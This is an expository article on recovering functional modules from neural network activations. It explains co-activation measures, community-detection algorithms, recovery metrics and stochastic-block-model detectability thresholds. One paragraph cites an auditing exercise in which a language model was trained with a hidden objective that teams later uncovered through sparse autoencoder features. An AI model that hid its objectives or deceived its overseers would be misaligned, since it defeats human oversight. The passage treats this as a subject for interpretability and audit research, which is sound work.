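# Limits on recovering functional modules from neural network activations

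## What are functional modules, and how are they sought in activation data?

A functional module in a neural network is a set of units that together carry out one part of the network's computation, such as adding two numbers or choosing between "is" and "are". If training produces such sets, it does not label them, so researchers look for them by recording which units are active on which inputs and grouping the units that tend to be active together. They borrow grouping methods from community detection, the part of network science that searches graphs for densely linked groups. Mathematicians have proved that groups planted in a random graph can be impossible to find. This result may not carry over to trained networks, where researchers build the graph from measurements on many inputs and can always record more.

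### Neurons, features and attributions

A neural network passes an input through a series of layers. Each neuron in a layer multiplies the outputs of earlier neurons by learned weights, adds the products and applies a simple nonlinear function. The result is the neuron's activation on that input. In a language model, the input is text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and every neuron has an activation at every token.

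Many researchers work with sparse autoencoder (SAE) features instead of neurons, because the features tend to be easier to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network trained to rebuild the activations of the first. Its encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a long list of coefficients $f_i$, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds $x$ as a sum of fixed directions, $\hat{x} = \sum_i f_i d_i + b$, where each direction $d_i$ is a feature. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the number of non-zero coefficients. The method assumes that networks represent concepts as directions, add them together, and use only a few at once (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024, *The Geometry of Concepts*). The SAE studied in that paper, for one layer of the language model Gemma-2-2b, has about 16,000 features, of which 41 on average are active at a time.

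A unit can be active without mattering to the output. Attribution is an estimate of how much it did matter. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, score a neuron with activation $h$ on prompt $x$ by

$$a(x) = \left| h \, \frac{\partial \log p(\hat{y} \mid x)}{\partial h} \right|,$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the model's most probable next token. To a first approximation this is the change in that token's log-probability if the neuron's activation dropped to zero.

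Below, "unit" means either a neuron or a feature. There are $N$ units, $K$ modules and $T$ inputs. When all modules are the same size, each has $m = N/K$ units.

### Wiring and job

Sun and Guyon (2023) acknowledge in *Modularity in Deep Learning* that "module" has no universally agreed definition, though the definitions all describe an entity that breaks down into sub-entities. In neural networks, the word has two main meanings. A structural module is a set of neurons densely connected to each other and sparsely connected to the rest, and anyone with the weights can look for one without running the network. A functional module is a set of units that serve a common function. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) built both structural and functional graphs of image classifiers. The structural graph linked neurons by the size of the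 weight between them, so it connected only adjacent layers. The functional graph used the squared rank correlation of their activations, which can connect any two neurons.

Structural and functional modules need not coincide. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, cite experiments in which even extremely sparse wiring between parts of a network did not guarantee that the parts processed different information. Similarly, in brains, anatomical modules tend to be compact in space and functional ones spread out, and the two do not match one-to-one, according to Betzel (2020) in *Community detection in network neuroscience*.

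Lange and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of functional similarity. Two units are similar "upstream" if they respond alike to changes in the input, and "downstream" if they affect the output alike. Correlated activation is an upstream measure, while attribution is mostly a downstream one. Units can be similar in either sense without sharing a function. For example, a page of French law activates both the units that handle French and the units that handle law, so on a data set full of such pages the two sets would look like one.

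Modules appeal to people concerned with AI safety because someone could examine each part of a model separately. Li and colleagues note that behaviour alone may not reveal whether a harmless-looking answer is deceptive. They cite an exercise in which researchers trained a language model to have a hidden objective and challenged other teams to identify it. One team did so quickly by looking at SAE features. An auditor who used modules this way would want to know how often the search for them misses one.

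### Building the co-activation matrix

A co-activation matrix is a table of how often, or how strongly, each pair of units is active on the same inputs. An invented example has $N = 6$ neurons, $T = 5$ inputs and $K = 2$ modules of $m = 3$ neurons each. Neurons 1 to 3 form one module, and neurons 4 to 6 form the other. The activations are as follows.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Input 5 |
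|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neuron 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neuron 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Neuron 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Neuron 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Neuron 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The simplest matrix counts the inputs on which both neurons are above zero. The diagonal holds each neuron's own total.

| Counts | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
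| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Neuron 6 makes the counts an unreliable guide to the modules because it is active on four of the five inputs and so coincides with nearly every other neuron. Its count with neuron 3, which is in the other module, is 2, the same as its count with neuron 4, which is in its own.

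For on/off activity the phi coefficient corrects for this. Let $n_{11}$ be the number of inputs on which both neurons are active, $n_{00}$ the number on which neither is, and $n_{10}$ and $n_{01}$ the numbers on which only the first or only the second is. Then

$$\phi = \frac{n_{11} n_{00} - n_{10} n_{01}}{\sqrt{(n_{11}+n_{10})(n_{01}+n_{00})(n_{11}+n_{01})(n_{10}+n_{00})}}.$$

This gives $(2 \cdot 0 - 1 \cdot 2)/\sqrt{24} = -0.41$ for neurons 3 and 6, and $(2 \cdot 1 - 0 \cdot 2)/\sqrt{24} = +0.41$ for neurons 4 and 6. The coefficients have opposite signs even though the two pairs had equal counts.

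Pearson correlation also uses the strengths. It multiplies the two neurons' deviations from their own means, sums the products over inputs, and divides by the square root of the product of their summed squared deviations. Phi is the same formula applied to zeros and ones. Neurons 1 and 2 switch on and off together, so their phi is 1, but their strengths differ and their Pearson correlation is $7/8$. The next table shows Pearson correlations above the diagonal and phi coefficients below it.

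| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.88 | 0.88 | −0.63 | −0.88 | −0.75 |
| 2 | 1.00 | – | 0.88 | −0.63 | −0.88 | −0.50 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | – | −0.88 | −1.00 | −0.71 |
| 4 | −0.67 | −0.67 | −1.00 | – | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| 5 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −0.67 | 0.67 | – | 0.71 |
| 6 | −0.61 | −0.61 | −0.41 | 0.41 | 0.61 | – |

Both measures separate the modules cleanly here as long as their signs are kept. Lange and colleagues take absolute values of the covariance and Hod and colleagues square the correlation, because their clustering methods need non-negative links. On this table, that step would obscure the modules. Neurons 1 and 5 are never active together, but their absolute phi of 1.00 would give them a stronger link than neurons 1 and 3, whose phi is 0.67.

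Real pipelines involve further choices of this sort. Li and colleagues treat two features as co-occurring if both are active anywhere in the same block of 256 tokens, which detects shared topics more than activity on the same token. Shilov and colleagues keep the five neurons with the highest attribution in each layer and count how many prompts select both members of a pair. They then convert the count to a z-score, which measures how far it exceeds what the two neurons' separate frequencies would predict. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026), a study of models of single-cell biology, uses pointwise mutual information, $\log_2 \frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)P(j)}$, for the same purpose.

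### Clustering it

Every method in this part treats the matrix as a weighted graph, with units as nodes and entries $A_{ij}$ as link weights.

Spectral clustering, in the basic version that von Luxburg (2007), in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, describes, starts from the Laplacian $L = D - A$, where $D$ is the diagonal matrix of row sums. For any assignment of numbers $f_i$ to the nodes,

$$f^\top L f = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{ij} A_{ij} (f_i - f_j)^2,$$

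which is small when strongly linked nodes receive similar numbers. The method computes the $K$ eigenvectors of $L$ with the smallest eigenvalues, uses each node's $K$ entries as its coordinates, and runs k-means, a standard routine that groups points around $K$ centres. If only the positive phi coefficients in the table become links, the graph falls into two disconnected pieces. All the neurons in a piece then get identical coordinates, and k-means has almost nothing left to do. The user has to supply $K$.

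Modularity maximisation needs no $K$. It scores a division by comparing the link weight inside groups with what chance would put there. With $k_i$ for the total link weight at node $i$ and $W$ for the total in the graph, the score is

$$Q(\gamma) = \frac{1}{2W} \sum_{ij} \left( A_{ij} - \gamma \frac{k_i k_j}{2W} \right) \delta_{g_i g_j},$$

where $\delta_{g_i g_j}$ is 1 if $i$ and $j$ are in the same group and 0 otherwise. The term $k_i k_j / 2W$ is the expected weight between $i$ and $j$ if links fell at random but every node kept its total. The resolution parameter $\gamma$ is 1 in the original definition; raising it favours smaller groups. Newman (2016), in *Community detection in networks*, proved that for the right $\gamma$, maximising this score is the same as fitting a planted partition by maximum likelihood, with a correction for nodes of unequal degree. (The planted partition is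 a random graph with one link probability inside groups and another between them.) So the practitioners' score has a built-in assumption, that all groups are statistically alike.

Finding the best division exactly is computationally intractable, and most people use a heuristic. The best known is the Louvain algorithm, from Blondel, Guillaume and colleagues (2008), in *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks*. Every node starts in a group of its own. The algorithm visits the nodes in turn and moves each to the neighbouring group that raises $Q$ most, if any does. Moving a lone node $i$ into group $C$ changes $Q$ by $1/W$ times

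$$k_{i,C} - \gamma \frac{k_i \Sigma_C}{2W},$$

where $k_{i,C}$ is the link weight between $i$ and $C$, and $\Sigma_C$ is the sum of $k_j$ over the members of $C$. When no single move helps, each group becomes one node of a smaller graph and the process repeats.

The count matrix is a better test than phi because it keeps the misleading links. Without the diagonal, the node totals are 5, 5, 7, 4, 6 and 9, so $2W = 36$. The gains below are values of the expression above with $\gamma = 1$. Dividing them by $W = 18$ gives the change in $Q$.

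- Neuron 1 gains $2 - 25/36 = 1.31$ by joining neuron 2 and 1.03 by joining neuron 3, and would lose 0.25 with neuron 6. It joins neuron 2, which then stays where it is.
- Neuron 3 gains 2.06 with that pair and only 0.25 with neuron 6, whose large total counts against it.
- Neuron 4 joins neuron 5 (1.33, against 1.00 for neuron 6).
- Neuron 5 now does better with neuron 6 (1.50) than with neuron 4 (1.33), and leaves. Neuron 6 stays with it.

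The first sweep ends with {1, 2, 3}, {4} and {5, 6}. On the second, neuron 4 gains 2.33 by joining {5, 6}, and no neuron moves after that. In the condensed graph, a link of weight 5 joins the two groups. The expression for merging them is $5 - 17 \cdot 19/36 = -3.97$, which would change $Q$ by $-3.97/18 = -0.22$, so the algorithm stops at the planted modules with $Q = 0.22$. The null term serves the same purpose here as phi did earlier. The result depends on $\gamma$, and below about 0.56 a single group of six scores higher than the two modules.

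Louvain has a flaw that an example with six neurons is too small to show. A node that bridges two halves of a group can move to another group, leaving the halves in one group with no link between them. In *From Louvain to Leiden*, Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018) found that up to 25% of the groups in their experiments were badly connected and up to 16% were disconnected. Their Leiden algorithm adds a refinement phase between moving and condensing, in which each group can split into well-connected parts. They prove that the groups it returns are connected.

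Both algorithms can optimise other scores. Shilov and colleagues use Leiden to optimise the Constant Potts Model score, $\sum_c \left[ e_c - \gamma \binom{n_c}{2} \right]$, where $e_c$ is the link weight inside group $c$ and $n_c$ is its number of nodes. The parameter $\gamma$ acts as a minimum density for a group. With z-scores as weights, that density is an average z-score per pair, which presumably explains why their six values of $\gamma$ run from 32 to 1,024. They pool the groups from all six values, reasoning that no single resolution suits every mechanism.

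### When has a method recovered the modules?

When the true modules are known, the simplest score is agreement, which is the fraction of units placed in the correct group under the best matching of group labels. Random guessing among $K$ equal groups gives an agreement of about $1/K$. *Community detection and stochastic block models* (Abbe, 2017) defines the two standards that matter most here. A method achieves weak recovery if its agreement exceeds $1/K$ by some fixed amount, with probability approaching 1 as the number of nodes $N$ grows. It achieves exact recovery if it puts every node in its true group, again with probability approaching 1. Both definitions describe behavior as graphs grow without limit, but a trained network has a fixed size.

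Experimenters more often report one of two other scores. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) looks at pairs of units. Let $S$ be the number of pairs that share a group in both divisions, $a$ and $b$ the numbers that share a group in each division separately, and $E = ab/\binom{N}{2}$ the value of $S$ that chance would give. Then

$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{S - E}{\tfrac{1}{2}(a+b) - E},$$

which is 1 for identical divisions and averages 0 for random ones. Normalised mutual information (NMI) measures how much one division reveals about the other, usually divided by the mean of their two entropies.

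The scores can rank two results in opposite orders. Suppose a method puts neuron 3 in the wrong module and returns {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6}. Agreement is 5/6, ARI is 0.32 and NMI is 0.48. If the method instead puts every neuron in its own group, ARI falls to 0 but NMI rises to 0.56. *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection* (Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman, 2023) traces this to a bias in NMI towards too many groups, which is strong enough to change which algorithm looks best in a comparison. ARI is safer than NMI for judging recovery.

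### The question that phase transitions raise

Almost any clustering algorithm will return groups, even when the data has none. Abbe asks when such output is meaningful and whether the true groups can always be extracted. For the stochastic block model, a random graph in which the probability of a link between two nodes depends only on their hidden groups, the answers take the form of phase transitions. Below a definite signal strength, called the detectability threshold, a given class of methods does no better than guessing, however large the graph.

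Similarly, a trained network may contain a module that is real, in the sense that removing its units damages one identifiable ability, but that affects the co-activation matrix too weakly for clustering to detect. Shilov and colleagues search for modules among about 430,000 neurons in 30 layers of the language model Llama-3.1-8B, using ten million prompts, and the true number of modules, $K$, is unknown. In the block model, the graph is the only data available. A researcher studying a network can collect more data by raising $T$, and it matters a good deal whether this removes the detection threshold or only moves it.

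## When do groups planted in a random graph become impossible to find?

In a sparse random graph, planted groups become impossible to find when the surplus of links inside them is too small compared with the chance variation in links. For two equal groups, the critical surplus per node is the square root of the mean number of links per node. With more groups, fast methods can need a larger surplus than the minimum at which any method could find the groups.

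### The stochastic block model

The stochastic block model generates a graph by assigning each of $N$ nodes at random to one of $K$ hidden groups, then linking each pair of nodes independently with a probability that depends on their groups. In the planted partition, the symmetric case, this probability is $p_{in}$ for two nodes in the same group and $p_{out}$ for two nodes in different groups. The task is to recover the groups from the links alone, up to a renaming of the groups.

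Most of the theory is about sparse graphs, in which the mean degree $c$ (the average number of links per node) stays fixed as the graph grows. The probabilities then have to shrink, so authors write $p_{in} = c_{in}/N$ and $p_{out} = c_{out}/N$, which gives

$$c = \frac{c_{in} + (K-1)\,c_{out}}{K}.$$

Large real networks tend to be sparse. *Reconstruction and Estimation in the Planted Partition Model* (Mossel, Neeman and Sly, 2012) mentions a LinkedIn data set with about seven million nodes and only 30 million links.

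This sparsity makes a threshold possible. Reichardt and Leone (2013), in *(Un)detectable cluster structure in sparse networks*, first published in 2008, contrast sparse graphs with clouds of points. Any gap between two clouds, however small, can be detected with enough points. In a sparse graph, each added node brings another unknown label and only $c$ links, so the amount of evidence per label does not grow.

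### The threshold for two groups

With two groups of equal size, a node has on average $k_{in} = c_{in}/2$ links to its own group and $k_{out} = c_{out}/2$ to the other. *Graph spectra and the detectability of community structure in networks* (Nadakuditi and Newman, 2012) derives when the eigenvectors of the graph's matrix reveal the groups.

The adjacency matrix $A$ has a 1 for each linked pair and 0 elsewhere. Its average over all the graphs that the model could produce is

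$$\langle A \rangle = (k_{in} + k_{out})\, \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top + (k_{in} - k_{out})\, \mathbf{u}\mathbf{u}^\top,$$

where every entry of $\mathbf{1}$ is $1/\sqrt{N}$, and $\mathbf{u}$ has entries $+1/\sqrt{N}$ for one group and $-1/\sqrt{N}$ for the other. Anyone who could see $\langle A \rangle$ would read the groups off the signs of $\mathbf{u}$, however small the difference between $k_{in}$ and $k_{out}$.

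The observed matrix is $\langle A \rangle + X$, where $X$ holds the chance deviations. Its entries have mean zero and, on average, variance $c/N$. The eigenvalues of $X$ follow from the traces of its powers. The trace of $X^{2r}$ is a sum over closed walks of $2r$ steps, each contributing the product of the entries along it. If an entry occurs only once in a product, that product averages to zero. When the mean degree is large, the only walks that matter are those that use each entry exactly twice, and these run around a tree, passing along every branch once in each direction. There are $C_r$ tree shapes with $r$ branches (the Catalan numbers 1, 2, 5, 14 and so on) and about $N^{r+1}$ ways to choose the nodes, and each branch contributes a factor of $c/N$. The trace is therefore $N c^r C_r$ on average, and summing over $r$ gives

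$$\frac{1}{N} \left\langle \mathrm{Tr}\,(zI - X)^{-1} \right\rangle = \frac{z - \sqrt{z^2 - 4c}}{2c}.$$

The square root is imaginary when $z$ lies between $-2\sqrt{c}$ and $2\sqrt{c}$. The eigenvalues of $X$ lie in this interval, forming a continuous band with a semicircular density.

Now put the groups back. Subtracting the uninformative first term of $\langle A \rangle$ from $A$ leaves $B = \Delta\, \mathbf{u}\mathbf{u}^\top + X$, where $\Delta = k_{in} - k_{out}$. This is the matrix behind the modularity score when all nodes have the same expected degree. Suppose $v$ is an eigenvector of $B$ with eigenvalue $z$. Then $(zI - X)v = \Delta\, \mathbf{u}(\mathbf{u}^\top v)$. Multiplying both sides by $\mathbf{u}^\top (zI - X)^{-1}$ and cancelling $\mathbf{u}^\top v$ gives

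$$\frac{1}{\Delta} = \mathbf{u}^\top (zI - X)^{-1} \mathbf{u}.$$

The noise has no relation to the groups, so $\mathbf{u}$ is a typical direction as far as $X$ is concerned, and the right-hand side equals the averaged trace above. Solving for $z$ gives the eigenvalue that carries the groups:

$$z_1 = \Delta + \frac{c}{\Delta}.$$

Above the band, the averaged trace is never larger than $1/\sqrt{c}$, so the equation has a solution there only if $\Delta > \sqrt{c}$. At $\Delta = \sqrt{c}$ the eigenvalue is exactly $2\sqrt{c}$, the edge of the band. It sinks into the noise when

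$$k_{in} - k_{out} = \sqrt{k_{in} + k_{out}}.$$

For a mean degree of 16, the band ends at 8 and the critical surplus is 4, so a node at the threshold averages 10 links inside its group and 6 outside. Nadakuditi and Newman also derive the fraction of nodes that the signs of the top eigenvector's entries place in the right group. In the notation used here, it is $\Phi\big(\sqrt{\Delta^2/c - 1}\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

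| Links inside, outside | Surplus $\Delta$ | Eigenvalue carrying the groups | Nodes placed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 7 | 2 | none outside the band | 50% |
| 10, 6 | 4 | 8.0 (edge of the band) | 50% |
| 10.5, 5.5 | 5 | 8.2 | 77% |
| 11, 5 | 6 | 8.7 | 87% |
| 12, 4 | 8 | 10.0 | 96% |

In simulations on graphs of 100,000 nodes with mean degrees from 50 to 400, the formula closely matched the measured fraction except right at the transition, where the graphs' finite size smoothed the sharp corner in the predicted curve. The percentages for degree 16 are more approximate, because the derivation drops terms that matter when nodes have few links.

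The groups are hard to find because none of the labels are known at the start. If the correct labels of all the other nodes were known, a node averaging ten links to its own group and six to the other could be placed correctly about 84% of the time by counting its links, since the surplus averages 4 with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{16} = 4$.

### More groups and the Kesten-Stigum condition

For $K$ equal groups the condition becomes

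$$|c_{in} - c_{out}| > K\sqrt{c}.$$

The condition is easier to interpret in terms of $\lambda = (c_{in} - c_{out})/(Kc)$, which measures how much a link reveals about the labels of the two nodes it joins. Linked nodes have the same label with probability $\lambda + (1-\lambda)/K$, so links are uninformative when $\lambda = 0$. The condition then becomes $c\lambda^2 > 1$. About $c^r$ nodes lie $r$ links away from a given node, and each of their labels has a correlation of $\lambda^r$ with that node's label. Summed over these nodes, the signal is about $(c\lambda)^r$ and the chance variation is about $\sqrt{c^r}$. Their ratio is $(c\lambda^2)^{r/2}$, which grows with distance if $c\lambda^2 > 1$ and shrinks if $c\lambda^2 < 1$. Kesten and Stigum found this boundary, now called the Kesten-Stigum threshold, in 1966 while studying branching processes.

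At a mean degree of 16, $\lambda$ must exceed 1/4 regardless of the number of groups. With four groups, a node at this detection threshold has an average of 7 links inside its group and 3 to each of the others, so most of its links leave the group. With ten groups, the averages are 5.2 inside and 1.2 to each other group.

Decelle, Krzakala and colleagues (2011), in *Inference and Phase Transitions in the Detection of Modules in Sparse Networks*, reached the same condition from belief propagation, an algorithm that keeps, for each link, an estimate of one end's group probabilities and updates all the estimates in rounds. Setting every estimate to $1/K$ always satisfies its equations but reveals nothing about the groups. A small random disturbance to this solution grows by a factor of $|\lambda|\sqrt{c}$ in each round, so above the threshold the algorithm moves away from it. They conjectured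 that recovery is easy above the Kesten-Stigum threshold and impossible by any method well below it, and that for some values of $K$ there is a regime in between where the graph contains enough information to recover the groups but no fast algorithm can do so. Their argument came from statistical physics and was not a proof, but their simulations of a standard benchmark, with four groups and 16 links per node, showed the transition where they predicted it.

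### Why the graph looks like one without groups

Mossel and colleagues proved the impossibility half of the conjecture for two groups. At or below the threshold, even if someone reveals one node's label, the probability that any other given node has the same label still tends to 1/2. The proof starts from the fact that the surroundings of a node in a sparse graph are almost always a tree. Earlier work had shown that, on trees below the threshold, labels far from the root give no information about the root's label. Most of the rest of the proof deals with missing links, each of which is weak evidence that two nodes belong to different groups. Mossel, Neeman and Sly and, independently, Massoulié proved the other half by finding efficient algorithms that work right up to the threshold, as *How Robust are Reconstruction Thresholds for Community Detection?* (2015) recounts.

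Below the threshold one cannot even tell reliably whether the graph has groups. The natural thing to check is short cycles, since groups create extra triangles. In a graph with two groups, the number of cycles of length $k$ is approximately Poisson with mean

$$\frac{c^k + \Delta^k}{2k},$$

and without groups the $\Delta^k$ is missing. A graph with mean degree 16 and no groups has about 683 triangles, give or take 26, whether it has a thousand nodes or a billion. Groups with 10 links inside and 6 outside raise the average to 693, well within the scatter. Longer cycles do worse, with a surplus of 0.3 standard deviations at length six against 0.4 for triangles. With 12 links inside and 4 outside the surplus is more than 3 standard deviations for triangles and 18 at length six.

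In general, the squared ratio of surplus to scatter at length $k$ is $t^k/2k$, where $t = \Delta^2/c$. Summed over all lengths from three up, this is finite whenever $t < 1$, so cycles of every length together provide only a bounded amount of evidence. The proof shows that there is no better evidence elsewhere. It takes the ratio of a labelled graph's probability under the block model to its probability under a model with no groups, and computes the mean square of that ratio, which tends to

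$$\frac{e^{-t/2 - t^2/4}}{\sqrt{1-t}}.$$

This is the exponential of the sum over cycles, which is finite for $t < 1$. That finiteness, together with a further argument that keeps the ratio away from zero, makes the two models contiguous, meaning that any event whose probability tends to zero in one also has probability tending to zero in the other. It follows that no test can separate the models with an error rate that goes to zero, and that no one can estimate $c_{in}$ and $c_{out}$ from the graph. *Information-theoretic thresholds for community detection in sparse networks* (2016) extends the method to more than two groups, where a bound on the same mean square again rules out both detection and recovery.

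When the number of groups grows with the graph, counting triangles can detect that groups exist at any fixed signal strength, including strengths far too weak to recover which nodes belong to them. Chin, Mossel and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Stochastic block models with many communities and the Kesten–Stigum bound*.

### Getting every node right

The results so far concern weak recovery, which means finding a grouping that beats chance. Exact recovery is impossible in a sparse graph because a fraction $e^{-c}$ of the nodes, where $c$ is the mean degree, have no links, and others have most of their links in the wrong group. If nodes average 12 links inside their group and 4 outside, the second problem affects about 1.4% of them. Moore (2017), in *The Computer Science and Physics of Community Detection*, explains that such nodes disappear only if the mean degree grows at least in proportion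 to $\log N$.

A short calculation gives the threshold for two equal groups. When degrees grow like $\log N$, the chance that a node has more links outside its group than inside shrinks like $e^{-(\sqrt{k_{in}} - \sqrt{k_{out}})^2}$, apart from slower-moving factors. For the expected number of such nodes among $N$ to go to zero, we need

$$\sqrt{k_{in}} - \sqrt{k_{out}} > \sqrt{\ln N}.$$

This condition, which Abbe's survey states in an equivalent form, is also sufficient, and efficient algorithms succeed when it holds. Unlike the Kesten-Stigum condition, it becomes harder to meet as the graph grows. In a graph of 100,000 nodes with 6 links per node leaving the group, it requires about 34 links per node inside the group, while weak recovery requires 10. Finding most of each module would usually be enough, so the weak threshold is more relevant.

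### The information-computation gap

Efficient algorithms achieve weak recovery above the Kesten-Stigum threshold for every fixed number of groups $K$. What happens below the threshold depends on $K$, and sometimes on whether links are more common inside groups (assortative) or between them (disassortative).

| Groups | Weak recovery below the Kesten-Stigum threshold |
|---|---|
| 2 | Impossible by any method |
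| 3 | Impossible once the mean degree is above some constant; open for lower degrees |
| 4, assortative | Impossible once the mean degree is above some constant; open for lower degrees |
| 4, disassortative | Impossible at high mean degree; at low mean degree, possible for some signal strengths by exhaustive search |
| 5 or more | Possible for some signal strengths by exhaustive search |

Mossel, Sly and Sohn (2022) proved the impossibility results for three and four groups in *Exact Phase Transitions for Stochastic Block Models and Reconstruction on Trees*. For four disassortative groups, physicists had predicted that the behavior changes at a mean degree of about 22.3. Mossel and colleagues found the same value in the corresponding problem on trees and proved that, below this degree, the Kesten-Stigum condition is not the true limit for the tree problem.

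Exhaustive search tries all $K^N$ labelings, which is infeasible for any graph of interest. The information-computation gap is the range of signal strengths where exhaustive search would succeed but no efficient method is known.

The hard range is narrow when there are few groups. Decelle and colleagues thought it too narrow in assortative graphs to show up in realistic situations. It is easier to see in the extreme disassortative case, where no links fall inside groups. With five groups, the Kesten-Stigum threshold in that case is at a mean degree of 16. Ghandali (2026), in *Slow Beats Fast at the Kesten-Stigum Threshold*, simulated graphs of up to 300,000 nodes. From a mean degree of about 12.8, belief propagation stayed at the true labels if it started there, but every algorithm that started without information about the labels did no better than chance inside the hard range.

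With many groups, the gap between the information limit and the Kesten-Stigum threshold is wide. When $K$ grows with $N$, $c\lambda$ is close to the number of links a node has inside its own group. Chin and colleagues proved that exhaustive search achieves weak recovery if $c\lambda$ is above 14, and that no method can if it is below 1. The Kesten-Stigum condition is $c\lambda > \sqrt{c}$. At a mean degree of $c = 400$, that threshold is about 20 links inside the group, while the information limit is between 1 and 14, and the gap grows with the degree.

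### Low-degree polynomials

No one has proved that fast algorithms must fail inside the gap. *Low-degree lower bounds via almost orthonormal bases* (Carpentier, Giancola and colleagues, 2025) points out that the usual theory of hard problems does not apply, because NP-hardness concerns the worst possible input and here the input is random. Researchers instead prove that a broad class of algorithms fails.

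The most popular class is the polynomials of low degree in the entries $A_{ij}$. Each term is a product of a few entries, so it indicates whether a particular small pattern of links is present. The polynomial is a weighted count of such patterns. For example, the number of neighbours that nodes 1 and 2 have in common is $\sum_j A_{1j}A_{j2}$, a polynomial of degree 2. Each multiplication of a vector by $A$ raises the degree by one. Spectral methods need around $\log N$ multiplications, so polynomials of degree proportional to $\log N$ can approximate them. They can also approximate a simplified form of belief propagation.

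Chin and colleagues considered the task of deciding whether two given nodes share a group, and asked how strongly the best polynomial of degree $D$ correlates with the right answer. They proved that this correlation is at most a constant times $\sqrt{K/N}$ when the signal is below the Kesten-Stigum threshold by a fixed margin and the number of groups $K$ is at most $N^{1/2-\varepsilon}$, where $N$ is the number of nodes and $\varepsilon > 0$ is fixed. The bound holds even if $D$ is as large as a small power of $N$. Earlier proofs of this kind covered only up to about $N^{1/8}$ groups. Above the threshold, a polynomial of degree proportional to $\log N$ achieves a correlation that does not shrink as the graph grows.

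Concluding that every fast algorithm fails requires the conjecture that if polynomials of degree somewhat above $\log N$ fail, so does every polynomial-time algorithm. Li (2026), in *Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II*, notes that researchers have found counterexamples to the general form of the conjecture, but still regards the method as a valuable guide. The block model is one of the problems where the method has the best record, since for fixed $K$ low-degree polynomials start to work at the same point as the best known algorithms. Li also gives a simpler argument for hardness below the threshold. An efficient recovery method would yield a test that distinguishes graphs with groups from graphs without them, with very unequal error rates, and the low-degree heuristic rules out such a test. This argument relies on the same heuristic, so it adds little independent support.

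I would therefore treat the gap as well supported for a moderate number of groups, in the sense that a fast algorithm that succeeds below the threshold would have to work differently from nearly every algorithm now in use. But for a large number of groups, fast algorithms that succeed below the threshold do exist.

### More than √N groups

Efficient recovery is possible below the Kesten-Stigum threshold when there are more than about $\sqrt{N}$ groups, or equivalently when each group has fewer than about $\sqrt{N}$ members. Chin and colleagues proved this in 2025 for sparse graphs. Their algorithm scores a pair of nodes by a weighted count of the walks between them that never immediately turn back.

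A signal-to-noise estimate by Ghandali shows why small groups change the answer. For walks of length $\ell$, the score of a pair in the same group stands out from the scores of other pairs by a factor of roughly

$$(c\lambda^2)^{\ell/2} \, \frac{K}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

Below the Kesten-Stigum threshold the first part shrinks as the walks get longer. With few groups the second part is small as well, and no length works. With more than $\sqrt{N}$ groups the second part starts above 1, so the method can succeed if it stops before the first part has eaten up the advantage. The walks cannot be too short either. To connect most members of a group of size $N/K$, their length must satisfy $(c\lambda)^\ell > N/K$. If $K = N^\chi$, with $\chi$ between 1/2 and 1, a length that meets both requirements exists when

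$$c\,\lambda^{1/\chi} > 1.$$

This requires more than $c^{1-\chi}$ links inside the group, instead of more than $\sqrt{c}$. The theorem itself requires $c\lambda^{1/\chi} > C(\log c)^2$ with an unspecified constant $C$, so there may be no practical improvement at low mean degree.

Counting the neighbours that two nodes share is an even simpler method that can work in denser graphs, and Chin and colleagues use it to motivate their condition. Suppose an invented graph has a million nodes in 10,000 groups of 100, with $p_{in} = 0.5$ and $p_{out} = 0.003$. Each node has about 50 links inside its group and 3,000 outside, and $c\lambda^2$ is 0.81, below the Kesten-Stigum threshold. Two nodes share about 33.5 neighbours on average if they are in the same group and about 9.3 if they are not. If we pair up all nodes that share at least 27 neighbours, a typical node is matched with about 90 of the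 99 other members of its group and two nodes from other groups.

Two further papers extended the result to other densities. Carpentier, Giraud and Verzelen (2025), in *Phase Transition for Stochastic Block Model with more than √n Communities*, proved that polynomials of degree proportional to $\log N$ fail below the new threshold at every density. Apart from logarithmic factors, and for graphs at least as dense as the sparse ones above, the threshold is

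$$p_{in} - p_{out} \approx p_{out}^{\,1-\chi}.$$

They also showed that recovery above it is possible at certain intermediate densities by counting cliques (sets of nodes that all link to each other) or paths. Their follow-up, *Phase Transition for Stochastic Block Model with more than √n Communities (II)* (Carpentier, Giraud and Verzelen, 2025), covers every density of the form $p_{out} \approx N^{-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is a fraction between 0 and 1. Here they count rings of small clusters, in which every node links to all the nodes in the two neighbouring clusters. A few extra links attach each ring to the pair of nodes in question. Carpentier and colleagues say the best algorithms for these denser graphs appear to be unrelated to spectral methods.

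The upper and lower bounds still differ by logarithmic factors, and the case where $K$ is close to $\sqrt{N}$ is open. The change at $\sqrt{N}$ does not seem specific to graphs, since the problem of clustering points drawn from Gaussian distributions also changes there.

### The assumptions behind the thresholds

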